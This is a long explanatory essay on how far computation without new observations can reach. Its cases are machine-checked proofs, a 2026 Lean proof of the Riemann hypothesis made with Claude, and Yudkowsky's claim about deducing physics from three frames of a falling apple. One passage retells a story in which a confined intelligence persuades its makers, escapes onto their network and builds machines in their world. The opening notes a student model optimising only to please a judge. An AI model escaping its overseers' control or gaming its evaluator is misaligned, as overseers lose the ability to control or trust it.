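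A language model that acts as a fixed judge is somewhere in between. If its developers trained it on people's ratings, it contains information about what people like, and a student model can learn from that. But the bound above still applies. Once the student has learned all of that information, further verdicts add nothing about people, and the student can improve only at satisfying the judge.

Tests on real users or in a laboratory have no such limit. If a company shows customers two versions of a page, it has no program that determines which one they will prefer, and each new group of customers can reveal something more. The same is true when a chemist measures how fast a new compound breaks down.

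Checkers are usually ranked by reliability. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* puts proof checkers at the top, above trained models acting as judges, and puts a model's confidence in its own answers at the bottom. It reports a loose pattern in which systems with more reliable checkers show stronger self-improvement. Ranking checkers by whether they bring in external data gives a different order, because a proof checker brings in none, while a customer's clicks do even if the customer clicks the wrong button one time in ten.

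Software often needs both kinds of test. A system could prove by logic alone, without outside information, that a sorting program puts every list in the right order. But someone has to ask customers whether they find the program fast enough on their own phones, because that is a contingent fact.

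## What machine-found proofs added to mathematics: the Riemann hypothesis

With a proof checker, people can accept a mathematical argument that none of them has read. Mathematicians first had to decide whether to accept such arguments in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. The question came up again fifty years later over a much longer proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a far more famous statement.

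### The four-colour theorem

The four colour theorem is that any flat map can be coloured with at most four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Suppose some maps needed five, and take one with the fewest countries. It can't contain a country with exactly three neighbours. If it did, we could merge that country into one of its neighbours, colour the smaller map with four colours, and then restore the country in a colour its neighbours don't use.

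Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that any smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then spent more than 1,000 hours ruling them all out, using more complicated versions of the same reasoning.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer proof of the four-colour theorem changed what a proof is. Mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, meaning read it through and see that it works, but nobody could survey this one. They accepted it because experience had led them to trust computers. Tymoczko concluded that people know the theorem partly by experiment, and that mathematics is therefore partly empirical.

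Tyler Burge, another philosopher, replied in 1998 that relying on a machine need not make the knowledge empirical. People rely on their eyes to read a proof and on memory to follow it, but we don't count good eyesight as evidence for the theorem. Burge argued that we are entitled to believe what an apparently rational source tells us unless we have reason to doubt it, and that this can extend to a computer's output.

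Burge's reply is less convincing when there are known reasons for doubt. Programs have bugs, and people test for them, which looks like gathering ordinary empirical evidence. But careful readers can miss mistakes too. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody found the mistake for eleven years. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a proof of the theorem that the proof checker Coq could verify from start to finish, so readers no longer had to trust the special-purpose programs used in the 1976 proof.

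### What the Riemann hypothesis says

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The proof was written in the formal language Lean and ran to about 17 million lines.

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function:

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\dots=\prod_{p\ \text{prime}}\frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}.$$

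The product on the right has one factor for each prime number, so the function carries information about the primes. The formula works when $s$ is a complex number with real part above 1, and there is exactly one smooth way to extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also has infinitely many other zeros, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all of these have real part exactly 1/2.

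Each of these other zeros contributes an error to the standard estimate of how many primes there are below $x$. If a zero has real part $\beta$, its error grows roughly as $x^\beta$. The zeros come in pairs whose real parts add up to 1, so 1/2 is the best case. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, then for every $x$ from 2,657 upwards the estimate is off by less than

$$\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}.$$

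For the first trillion whole numbers, this bound allows an error of about 1.1 million in the estimated number of primes. The estimate is about 37.6 billion, and the actual error is 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). We can check this case by counting, but the bound also covers numbers far too large to check.

Almost every mathematician already believed the hypothesis. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) mentions a database of more than 103 billion of the relevant zeros, all with real part 1/2. But numerical evidence about primes can mislead. The standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number has been too high at every large number anyone has checked, yet John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low. The first such case probably lies near $10^{316}$.

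The hypothesis was thus a case of logical uncertainty. Yedidia and Aaronson built a Turing machine with 5,372 states that halts if and only if the hypothesis is false. Running the machine could refute the hypothesis but never prove it.

### From failure to proof in three months

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an earlier attempt by Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had, as a by-product, increased the share of zeros that mathematicians can prove to have real part 1/2. Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work, with 60 copies of itself checking them, while the people in charge did little more than encourage it. Scientific American quoted James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, as seeing "no pathway" from such methods to a proof of the hypothesis. Even a share of 100% wouldn't prove it, because infinitely many exceptions can make up 0% of the total, just as the powers of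 ten make up 0% of the whole numbers.

The work that succeeded ran from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided it in a four-page note, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge chose to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simpler "toy setting", and steered Claude towards a similar setting for the real problem. Claude then produced dozens of steps that amazed him, and he writes that it "far outpaced me near the finish line".

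It is hard to say what made the difference. Claude had almost no mathematical direction in August, while in the autumn it had a specialist who had been thinking about the problem since he was a student. But Alpöge also used a version of Claude available only inside Anthropic, and other results had appeared in the meantime. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026) cites a preprint that OpenAI dated 30 September. According to the preprint's title, there are no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. According to thezvi, the first entry in Alpöge's timeline, the "Stepanov determinant" of 6 October, was also an OpenAI announcement.

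Maynard's remark was about the August methods, and the later proof used a different approach. Other forecasts were less accurate. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested 35 days before the announcement that a proof might come around 2050.

### How the argument works

Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov. In the 1940s André Weil had proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov found a simpler method in 1969. To show that an equation has few solutions, he constructed a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero several times over. (For example, $(x-3)^2$ is zero twice at $x=3$.) A polynomial of degree $d$ that isn't zero everywhere has at most $d$ zeros, counted with repetitions. If each of $N$ solutions counts $m$ times, then

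$$N m \le d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \le \frac{d}{m}.$$

With a degree of 10,000 and 100 repetitions at each solution, the equation can have at most 100 solutions.

Mathematicians find a polynomial's repeated zeros by differentiating it. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so the method doesn't carry over directly. Alpöge writes that the ideas in the toy setting led him and Claude to try a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift imitating a repetition. Claude suggested a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts to bound a sum over primes up to $X$, which is a million lifts when $X$ is a trillion.

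Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since outlined the main argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. These properties conflict. For example, a nonzero whole number divisible by $2^{100}$ is at least $2^{100}$ in size, so any smaller multiple must be zero. The proof uses this kind of conflict to get bounds with the exponent 1/2.

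Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note about the proof on 2 December. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) explains that she considers a certain weighted sum over primes and samples it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. She proves that if the average of these samples stays below a certain limit, the Riemann hypothesis is true, because a zero in the wrong place would make the average exceed the limit. She relies on the Lean proof for the hardest part, which is showing that the average does stay below the limit.

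### What Lean checks and what it cannot

Lean began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for verifying software. Its kernel, a small piece of code, checks every step of a proof against basic logical axioms (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

Lean can accept a file that doesn't prove what its author claims. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three ways this can happen. The author may have added an axiom that assumes the hard part. The file may contain the word "sorry", which tells Lean to treat an unproved statement as proved. Or the formal statement may differ from the conjecture. For example, if someone defined "nontrivial zero" so that no number qualified, the formal version of the Riemann hypothesis would be easy to prove, but the proof would not establish the actual hypothesis.

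The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so Alpöge didn't write it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. It says that if $\zeta(s)=0$, and $s$ is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of $s$ is 1/2. It excludes 1 because Mathlib gives zeta an arbitrary value there, since Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the text of a lecture, mentions that the proof of this statement still read "sorry", which is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

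On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement on Alpöge's proof, endorsed by the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities certified the proof as valid and the formal version of the hypothesis as accurate. They had run several checkers, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept an invalid proof. They also ran the checks on an exported copy, in case the original files contained malicious code. Dozens of people had compiled the files without finding an error, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

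Andrew Sutherland of MIT published his own checks, which Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes. He compiled all 175,187 files (17,374,215 lines). Two separately developed checkers accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and about 3 minutes. A third reached its step limit on five files but accepted them once he raised the limit. Sutherland also confirmed that the theorem was Mathlib's version of the hypothesis and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Both he and the two communities had checked the statement, although the Hindustan Times still reported a few days later that no outsider had done so.

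Some trust is still necessary. Several programs could share a fault, though this is less likely when different people write them in different languages. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean's axioms also cannot prove their own consistency unless they are inconsistent. The same uncertainty applies to nearly everything mathematicians prove, so it is no special reason to doubt this proof.

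### The position in early December 2026

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers \$1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to pay. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

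Several groups are trying to make the proof readable. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published two much shorter Lean versions on 25 November. Techno-Science's *Hypothèse de Riemann* (2026) reports that Rubinstein finished checking the shorter one a day later and found no errors. Others are writing the argument in ordinary mathematical language.

| Version | Length | What it offers |
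|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's original, in Lean | 17.4 million lines | complete proof |
| Sernau and colleagues, readable version, in Lean | about 300,000 lines | complete proof |
| Sernau and colleagues, compact version, in Lean | about 76,000 lines | complete proof |
| rh-lean-roadmap project, in prose | 1,687 pages | detailed account; no full human review |
| Bartosz Naskręcki, in prose | 1,155 pages | detailed account; no full human review |
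| Rubinstein's draft of 22 November, in prose | 265 pages | incomplete account |
| Holtz, in prose | 6 pages | shows that one bound would be enough |

Some reports also mention a written version of the proof that is 250,000 pages long. That figure comes from Alpöge's note, and on 23 November he said it was a joke and apologised. In December, The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* still gave it as the length of the proof.

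A second proof may exist. Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician in Rome, had worked for almost twelve years, without AI, on a version of the hypothesis that covers a larger family of functions. A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Masullo's 940-page draft. Brian Conrad, Masullo's doctoral supervisor, considered it credible and without major gaps, according to a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* For now, though, the draft is a promising plan rather than a proof. Within about eight hours, several people had found problems in it with the help of AI models. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* adds that page 522 still has a note reminding Masullo to state and prove the main theorems.

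### Two other results of 2026

In July Alpöge used another model, Claude Fable 5, to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. The conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns maps built from polynomials, such as

$$(x,y)\mapsto(x+y^2,\;y).$$

We can undo this map with polynomials too, by sending $(u,v)$ to $(u-v^2,\,v)$. The Jacobian determinant, which measures how much a map stretches areas near each point, equals 1 everywhere in this example. The conjecture was that, in any number of dimensions, polynomials can undo any polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere.

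A counterexample is easy to check. Any such map over the complex numbers that polynomials can't undo must send two different inputs to the same output, so a sceptic can work out the determinant, put in the two inputs and compare the results. Several independent mathematicians verified Alpöge's counterexample, and nobody had to trust a long chain of software. Finding it was far harder than confirming it, as with the factors of 8,051.

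OpenAI's release of October 2026 is harder to assess because it is so large. OpenAI's page, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), counts 722 manuscripts, while Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors, so we can't tell from the total how many new theorems there are. People still need to check the manuscripts without formal proofs, and reading hundreds of them will take a long time.

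Even a formal proof can have a missing piece. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge released a paper with Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They claim that an initially calm fluid can reach infinite speed without any outside force. A few days later, the Hindustan Times noted that their proof depended on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

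### What went into the proof

The Riemann hypothesis is a logical fact, and neither Alpöge nor Claude measured anything in the world to prove it. The formal proof depends only on Lean's rules, its three standard axioms, and the definitions and theorems in Mathlib. By the test used throughout this report, the proof needed no external data after the model's training. A copy of the model with unlimited time could have found a valid proof by checking every possible Lean file in order.

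No real computer could find the proof by trying every possible text. If each of the 76,000 lines in the compact version had 40 characters, from an alphabet of 50, there would be more than $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ texts of that length. Claude and Alpöge were able to find a proof at least that long in six weeks because they had a good idea of where to look.

Much of that came from other people. Claude had learned from human text, including centuries of mathematics. Stepanov's method and theta lifts were decades old. Volunteers had built Mathlib, OpenAI had published its recent results, and Alpöge chose the approach.

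Most of this inherited mathematics follows logically from the axioms, so in principle a model could derive it with enough computation. But inheriting it saved an enormous amount of computation, and nobody knows how a model would do without it. AlphaGo Zero showed that a program could learn Go from the rules alone, without human games, but no system has yet started from the axioms and reached the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is therefore strong evidence that a model trained on human mathematics can go beyond it without new observations, but it is not evidence that the model could have found the proof without that training.

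People also chose the target. The axioms imply infinitely many theorems, and they don't mark the Riemann hypothesis as more important than a pointless identity between large numbers. Mathematicians cared about it because of a history that began with Riemann and could have gone differently. Claude needed to be told which statement to prove, or to have learned from human writing that people wanted it proved, but this information does not appear in the proof.

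### Whether the model only recombined what it had read

Recombining existing ideas doesn't distinguish machines from people, though language models are often criticized for doing only that with their training data. The criticism has some basis here, since by Alpöge's account the work began by joining two existing ideas, and the main tools were old. Every formal proof also combines axioms and earlier theorems by fixed rules. But the same is true of Stepanov's proof and Riemann's own theorems.

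Claude cannot have copied the whole proof, because no other proof was available. Masullo's draft was not public, and Conrad says it takes a completely different approach. Understanding AI reports that Tao, explaining in March why mathematicians prize the problem, expected a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or "a new connection between two previously unconnected areas". A new connection is a recombination, and finding it would have been a great achievement for anyone.

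Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, borrowed a comparison from the mathematician Daniel Litt, in which a library holds every possible book. Alpöge found the volume containing the proof and took it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the usual sense. Finding the right book is nearly all the work in such a library, because a reader who searched at random would find only gibberish, and many of the books that looked sensible would contain false proofs.

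A better version of the criticism is that Claude may have found a route through known mathematics without any deep new idea. It is too early to judge. Alpöge wrote on 24 November that his code "is full of garbage", and he expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary once somebody finds a simpler way. If the chain of theta lifts survives that simplification and is useful elsewhere, it will be hard to deny that it was a new idea, though Alpöge does not credit it to Claude alone.

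The evidence about who had which idea is much weaker than the evidence for the theorem. It comes from Alpöge, whose employer sells Claude, and he announced the result a day after the company's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and denied any commercial motive. Lean can check the proof regardless of his motives, but it can't check his account of how he and Claude divided the work.

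### Knowledge without understanding

Maynard was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct before others had finished checking it, but he found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. "We really wanted to know why it was true," he told The New York Times. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng denied that the result is mathematics at all. The Week quotes her as saying that a helicopter that could fly to the top of Everest would be a great achievement for helicopter technology but "nothing to do with mountaineering".

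Calegari teaches his students that understanding is the goal, yet he defended Alpöge. He wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things", and that work on the hypothesis could now begin. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London makes the same distinction in Head Topics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, where he says that understanding a proof may let people build on it, create new areas of mathematics and make new conjectures. He expects mathematicians to shorten the argument to under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000.

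Cheng's comparison applies better to the pleasure and skill of mathematics than to the knowledge gained. A person in the helicopter can still find out whether there is a flag on the summit. Similarly, people can now use the Riemann hypothesis as a theorem. *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions* (2026) already cites the Lean theorem and Sutherland's verification files.

Alpöge's proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for instance, the primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. This turns other conditional results into theorems. In 1976, Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that was certain to be right only if this wider hypothesis was true. Eric Bach later showed that, on the same assumption, the test only needs to try every base up to $2(\ln n)^2$. For a 100-digit number $n$, that is about 106,000 quick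 calculations. The practical gain is small, since mathematicians found a fast test in 2002 that needs no unproved hypothesis, but they now know that Miller's test is always right, which they could previously only assume.

As with the digits of pi, this is knowledge in the sense that people can state the result and build on it. Their reasons for believing it fit Tymoczko's account better than Burge's. The Lean community reran the proof on different checkers, looked for hidden assumptions and guarded against malicious code, much as scientists test an instrument before trusting its readings. The theorem itself remains a priori, because its truth doesn't depend on any of these tests.

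Mathematicians have long relied on work that they haven't checked themselves. The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra, originally took up more than 10,000 pages in hundreds of papers. Few people, if any, have read all of it. The project's leaders announced that it was complete in the early 1980s, but it had a serious gap that remained until 2004. A mathematician who uses the classification relies on the competence of colleagues, for which there is also empirical evidence. The Lean proof has probably had a more thorough line-by-line check than the classification.

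Knowing why a proof works, beyond knowing that it has been certified, often lets a person see where else it would work and where it would fail. Machines may be able to do some of this before people understand the proof. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions. According to Root.cz, the new Lean proof compiles but relies on three additional axioms. These are meant to restate published theorems, but someone still has to confirm that they do.

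Explaining the proof also relies largely on computation. Claude helped shorten the proof by 99.6%, Rubinstein wrote his draft with the help of three AI systems, and Holtz used ChatGPT for her note. None of them needed new observations of the world to explain the proof, but finding out whether an explanation works for its readers requires asking them.

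## How much physics could be deduced from three video frames of a falling apple

The law of gravity could have been different, so a system has to learn about it from observations, whereas whether the Riemann hypothesis is true depends only on logic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, suggested in *That Alien Message* (2008) that a very intelligent system would need few observations. He wrote that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a video of a falling apple.

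He said that after three frames general relativity would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration", though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", since Newton's theory might rank higher. He did not say that the frames would prove general relativity or even make it likely. He added that the superintelligence might guess the theory from a single frame that showed a bent blade of grass.

### The story and its moral

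The claim comes partway through a short story, set on an Earth where the average person would score 140 on our IQ tests. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one per second, and in about seven weeks they transmit 4,194,304 bits. Scientists work out that the bits form a grid, which could be a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. A second grid arrives ten years later and shows the objects moving. The third gives information about their acceleration, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the scientists expect.

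The senders turn out to be slow-witted beings running our universe as a simulation, which puts humanity in the position of an AI confined by its makers. People work out the senders' psychology, persuade their way onto the senders' internet and build nanomachines in the senders' world. This takes half a billion years on Earth but only three of the senders' days.

Yudkowsky argues that people use evidence very inefficiently. In theory, each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so twenty bits could reduce a million equally likely hypotheses to about one. He agrees with critics that finite data limit what anyone can deduce, but he thinks even Einstein was nowhere near that limit.

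New observations matter more in the story than this moral suggests. After ten years of work on the first grid, people still have two theories, the five-dimensional one and another in which the grid encodes a cellular automaton. They settle on one only after seeing the first 128 bits of the second grid. After seeing the third grid, they have to make a major change to the leading theory of how the objects move. One early commenter also objected that the people in the story had a lifetime of other experience to draw on.

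### What three frames contain

A high-definition frame has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels. At 24 bits each, that is about 50 million bits, or twelve times as many as one of the grids in the story. But few of those bits are relevant to gravity, and the second and third frames mostly repeat the first.

Suppose the camera takes 24 frames a second and somebody releases the apple at the moment of the first. By the third frame it has fallen

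$$\tfrac12 g t^2=\tfrac12\times 9.81\times\left(\tfrac{2}{24}\right)^2\approx 0.034\text{ m},$$

or 3.4 cm. If the picture shows an area two metres wide, each pixel covers about a millimetre. The apple moves about 8 pixels between the first two frames and 25 between the next two. Software that locates it to a tenth of a pixel could estimate its acceleration to within about 1.5%. Specifying a number between 0 and 20 that precisely takes about six bits. To express the result in metres and seconds, the system would also have to know the frame rate and the size of something in the picture.

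Three positions can't even show that the acceleration is constant. A curve of the form $y=a+bt+ct^2$ fits any three positions recorded at different times, however the apple moved, so testing for constant acceleration takes at least four frames.

The difference between Newton's theory and Einstein's is much too small to see. Near the Earth's surface, the relativistic correction is of the order of

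$$\frac{GM}{rc^2}\approx 7\times 10^{-10},$$

where $M$ and $r$ are the Earth's mass and radius. Seven parts in 10 billion of 3.4 cm is roughly 0.02 nanometres, which is smaller than an atom. A perfect camera would hardly help, because a slightly different value for the Earth's mass would produce almost exactly the same change.

These figures show that the fall itself gives no reason to prefer general relativity to Newton's theory. They don't refute Yudkowsky's claim, because a system can think of a theory without being able to test it.

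### titotal's reply

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined Yudkowsky's claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). He takes it to mean that the superintelligence would find Newtonian gravity highly probable after three frames, and general relativity fairly likely after one frame of an apple and one of some grass. This is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote, but titotal argues that merely writing down the equations wouldn't count as deducing them, since a monkey at a typewriter could do that.

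He accepts that a system could learn a lot from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near its centre move further across the picture than marks near its edge. Some marks vanish at one side while new ones appear at the other. The system could guess from these changes that it is looking at a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame would let it consider acceleration. After that, each frame adds less. For example, the system could have predicted most of frame 21 from the first 20.

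A video of two falling apples might even count against Newton's theory that all masses attract each other, because the apples fall side by side without visibly approaching. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the attraction is about $2.7\times10^{-12}$ newtons. In empty space, each would move just over a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is about ten times too small, which doesn't affect his argument.) A gentle breeze exerts billions of times as much force on an apple. To measure such an attraction in the laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed balls weighing about 160 kg and an enclosure that kept out draughts.

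Many other explanations fit the falling apple just as well. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could exert a constant force on everything above it. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture that is about $10^{25}$ times as massive as anything in it. titotal thinks Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, counts against such an object.

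In his view, the grass doesn't help much, because its shape depends on its density and internal structure, which a webcam can't measure. He reveals that both of his example pictures were computer-generated, by software that contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. He concludes that an AI with the same information could find the laws of physics much faster than people did, but not without the experiments.

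### Many laws fit the same frames

The observations are compatible with more than one theory, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. The table below compares some of these theories, assuming that there is no air and that the apple starts with the same acceleration in each.

| Why the apple falls | Extra distance by the third frame, compared with constant acceleration |
|---|---|
| The room is on a steadily accelerating spaceship | none |
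| The ground exerts a constant force in proportion to mass | none |
| The Earth's pull weakens with the square of the distance from its centre | 0.06 nanometres |
| The Earth's pull weakens with the cube of that distance | 0.09 nanometres |

An atom is at least 0.1 nanometres across. Air resistance would change the fall by a few thousandths of a millimetre, which is tens of thousands of times larger than any difference in the table. The spaceship is particularly hard to rule out because Einstein built general relativity on the idea that nobody in a small closed room can tell gravity from acceleration. If his theory is true, a video from inside such a room can't distinguish them either.

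Bayes' theorem shows what computation can do about this. For two theories $A$ and $B$ and some data $D$,

$$\frac{\Pr(A\mid D)}{\Pr(B\mid D)}=\frac{\Pr(D\mid A)}{\Pr(D\mid B)}\times\frac{\Pr(A)}{\Pr(B)}.$$

If both theories predict the frames equally well, the middle fraction is 1, and the video doesn't change the ratio between their probabilities. A superintelligence could list more theories than people can, work out exactly what each one predicts and rank them by simplicity. But analysing the same frames for longer wouldn't give it new evidence to decide between theories that predict those frames equally well.

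### What Yudkowsky's defenders say

Some of titotal's readers argued that he was wrong to treat Newton's theory as the natural starting point. Both theories predict nearly the same force between ordinary objects, so observing that force favours neither. Einstein's equation is also short:

$$R_{\mu\nu}-\tfrac12 R\,g_{\mu\nu}+\Lambda g_{\mu\nu}=\kappa T_{\mu\nu}.$$

The symbols on the left describe the curvature of space and time, and $T_{\mu\nu}$ describes the matter and energy in them. The equation looks much harder to people than Newton's law, but a superintelligence might find curved spaces as familiar as we find flat ones.

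titotal replied that anyone programming a falling apple would use neither theory, because constant acceleration is simpler and looks the same. A defender answered that this confuses a law that is easy to simulate with one that is simple to state. titotal then accepted that general relativity might be the simpler theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew, including the laws of electricity and magnetism and the constant speed of light. Three frames of an apple do not provide that knowledge.

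Other readers pointed out that the picture contains much more than a moving object. Water drops bend light, shadows reveal where the light comes from, and the existence of apples and cameras suggests a universe with complicated chemistry. A superintelligence might work out which simple laws could produce such a universe and find general relativity among them. This seems to be the best defence because it doesn't rely on tiny differences in how the apple falls, but it is very speculative. A webcam reduces the spectrum of light at each pixel to three numbers, which discards most of what physicists use to study atoms. Nobody has shown that the remaining clues would lead to general relativity rather than to another theory in which apples could exist.

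### Solomonoff's theory of induction

The strongest theoretical case for learning a lot from little data comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s proposed a general way to assign probabilities to hypotheses. It treats each hypothesis as a program that prints observations and gives a program of length $|p|$ bits a weight of $2^{-|p|}$, as in Chaitin's halting probability. The total weight of some data $x$ is

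$$M(x)=\sum_{p\text{ prints }x\ldots}2^{-|p|},$$

where the sum covers the programs whose output begins with $x$. If two programs print the same frames and one is ten bits shorter, it gets 1,024 times the weight. To predict the next frame, we compare the weights of all the ways the data could continue.

A program that stores every pixel of three frames could be up to 150 million bits long. One of titotal's readers guessed that general relativity takes less than a kilobyte (about 8,000 bits). If a program could derive the frames from such laws and a short description of the scene, it would be far shorter than the one that stores the pixels, which would give it an overwhelming advantage.

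But a program that uses general relativity also has to be shorter than programs that use cruder physics. As another reader noted, most of its length would specify that there is a camera, an apple and a planet, and how these produce the pixels. General relativity saves no bits in describing the fall, since constant acceleration gives the same pixels. The program would be shorter only if general relativity shortened the rest of the description, and it isn't clear that it would.

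The ranking also depends on the programming language. Changing the language can change the programs' relative lengths by up to a constant number of bits. A language with curved geometry built in could rank Einstein's theory above Newton's, and one designed for flat space could do the reverse. This hardly matters with enough relevant data, but when two theories predict the same frames, the ranking set by the language is never corrected.

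Even a sensible preference for simplicity can lead to errors in the details. The physicist Matt Strassler describes general relativity as elegant without the term containing $\Lambda$, the cosmological constant, but the universe doesn't satisfy that simpler equation. Astronomers had to measure $\Lambda$, which they did in 1998.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, because that would require knowing what every program eventually prints. Even with a time limit on each program, a computer would have to try about $10^{903}$ strings of 3,000 bits. Yudkowsky describes the method as a theoretical limit for someone with infinite computing power, and says he would bet that no superintelligence will come close to it.

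The theory also makes one reading of his claim trivial. Every law that a program can simulate has some weight before the first frame arrives, so in that sense general relativity is already a hypothesis. His claim is interesting only if "under direct consideration" means that a real system would pick general relativity out from an enormous number of alternatives.

### Having a hypothesis and knowing that it is true

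*Einstein's Arrogance*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, argues that picking out the right theory takes most of the evidence needed to believe it. With 100 million candidates, a test that false theories pass only one time in a million still leaves about a hundred false ones. Singling out the right one takes about 27 bits of evidence. Yudkowsky reasons that if Einstein had enough evidence to think of the correct equations, he probably had enough to be confident in them before anyone tested their new predictions.

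A commenter replied that Einstein could have been lucky, since most theorists who are sure of their theories turn out to be wrong. The argument also doesn't apply to a system that lists simple equations as candidates, because it may have thousands of them and no evidence that favours the right one.

Einstein had far more to work with than three frames. *Einstein's Speed*, which Yudkowsky published the day before his story, explains that Einstein extended patterns he had found in other laws of physics and knew that an object's resistance to acceleration is always proportional to its weight. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a later response to the apple claim, argues that intelligence can skip steps only by reusing knowledge that came from somewhere else. Einstein later gave more credit to mathematics, writing that no collection of facts could lead to equations as complicated as those of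 general relativity. *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity* (2015) calls the story of a lone genius following mathematical beauty a myth that Einstein did more than anyone to spread.

Einstein's notebooks show that someone can have the right hypothesis without knowing it. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Einstein Lost His Bearings, and With Them, General Relativity* (2018), he wrote down nearly the final equations of general relativity about two years before he published them. He then made a mistake, turned away from them and spent those two years reconsidering the theory. In his case, more calculation was part of what helped him recognize the right hypothesis.

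But he couldn't have learned by calculation whether the corrected theory described the world. A superintelligence could work out from the equations alone that starlight passing close to the Sun should bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian value, and that an eclipse would be a good time to check. Somebody would still have to photograph the stars to find out how much the light actually bends.

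## What simulation can and cannot tell us about molecules

A system that has only a video of a falling apple can't determine which law of gravity is true. Chemists have the opposite problem. They have had the equations that govern nearly all of chemistry since the 1920s, but working out what those equations imply for a particular molecule often takes too much computation. Physicists needed experiments to establish that the equations describe nature, because that is a contingent fact. But the equations' implications for water or benzene follow logically, so in principle computation alone can find them.

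### Why exact answers are unaffordable

If we treat the nuclei of a molecule as fixed points, its electrons obey the Schrödinger equation,

$$\hat H\Psi=E\Psi.$$

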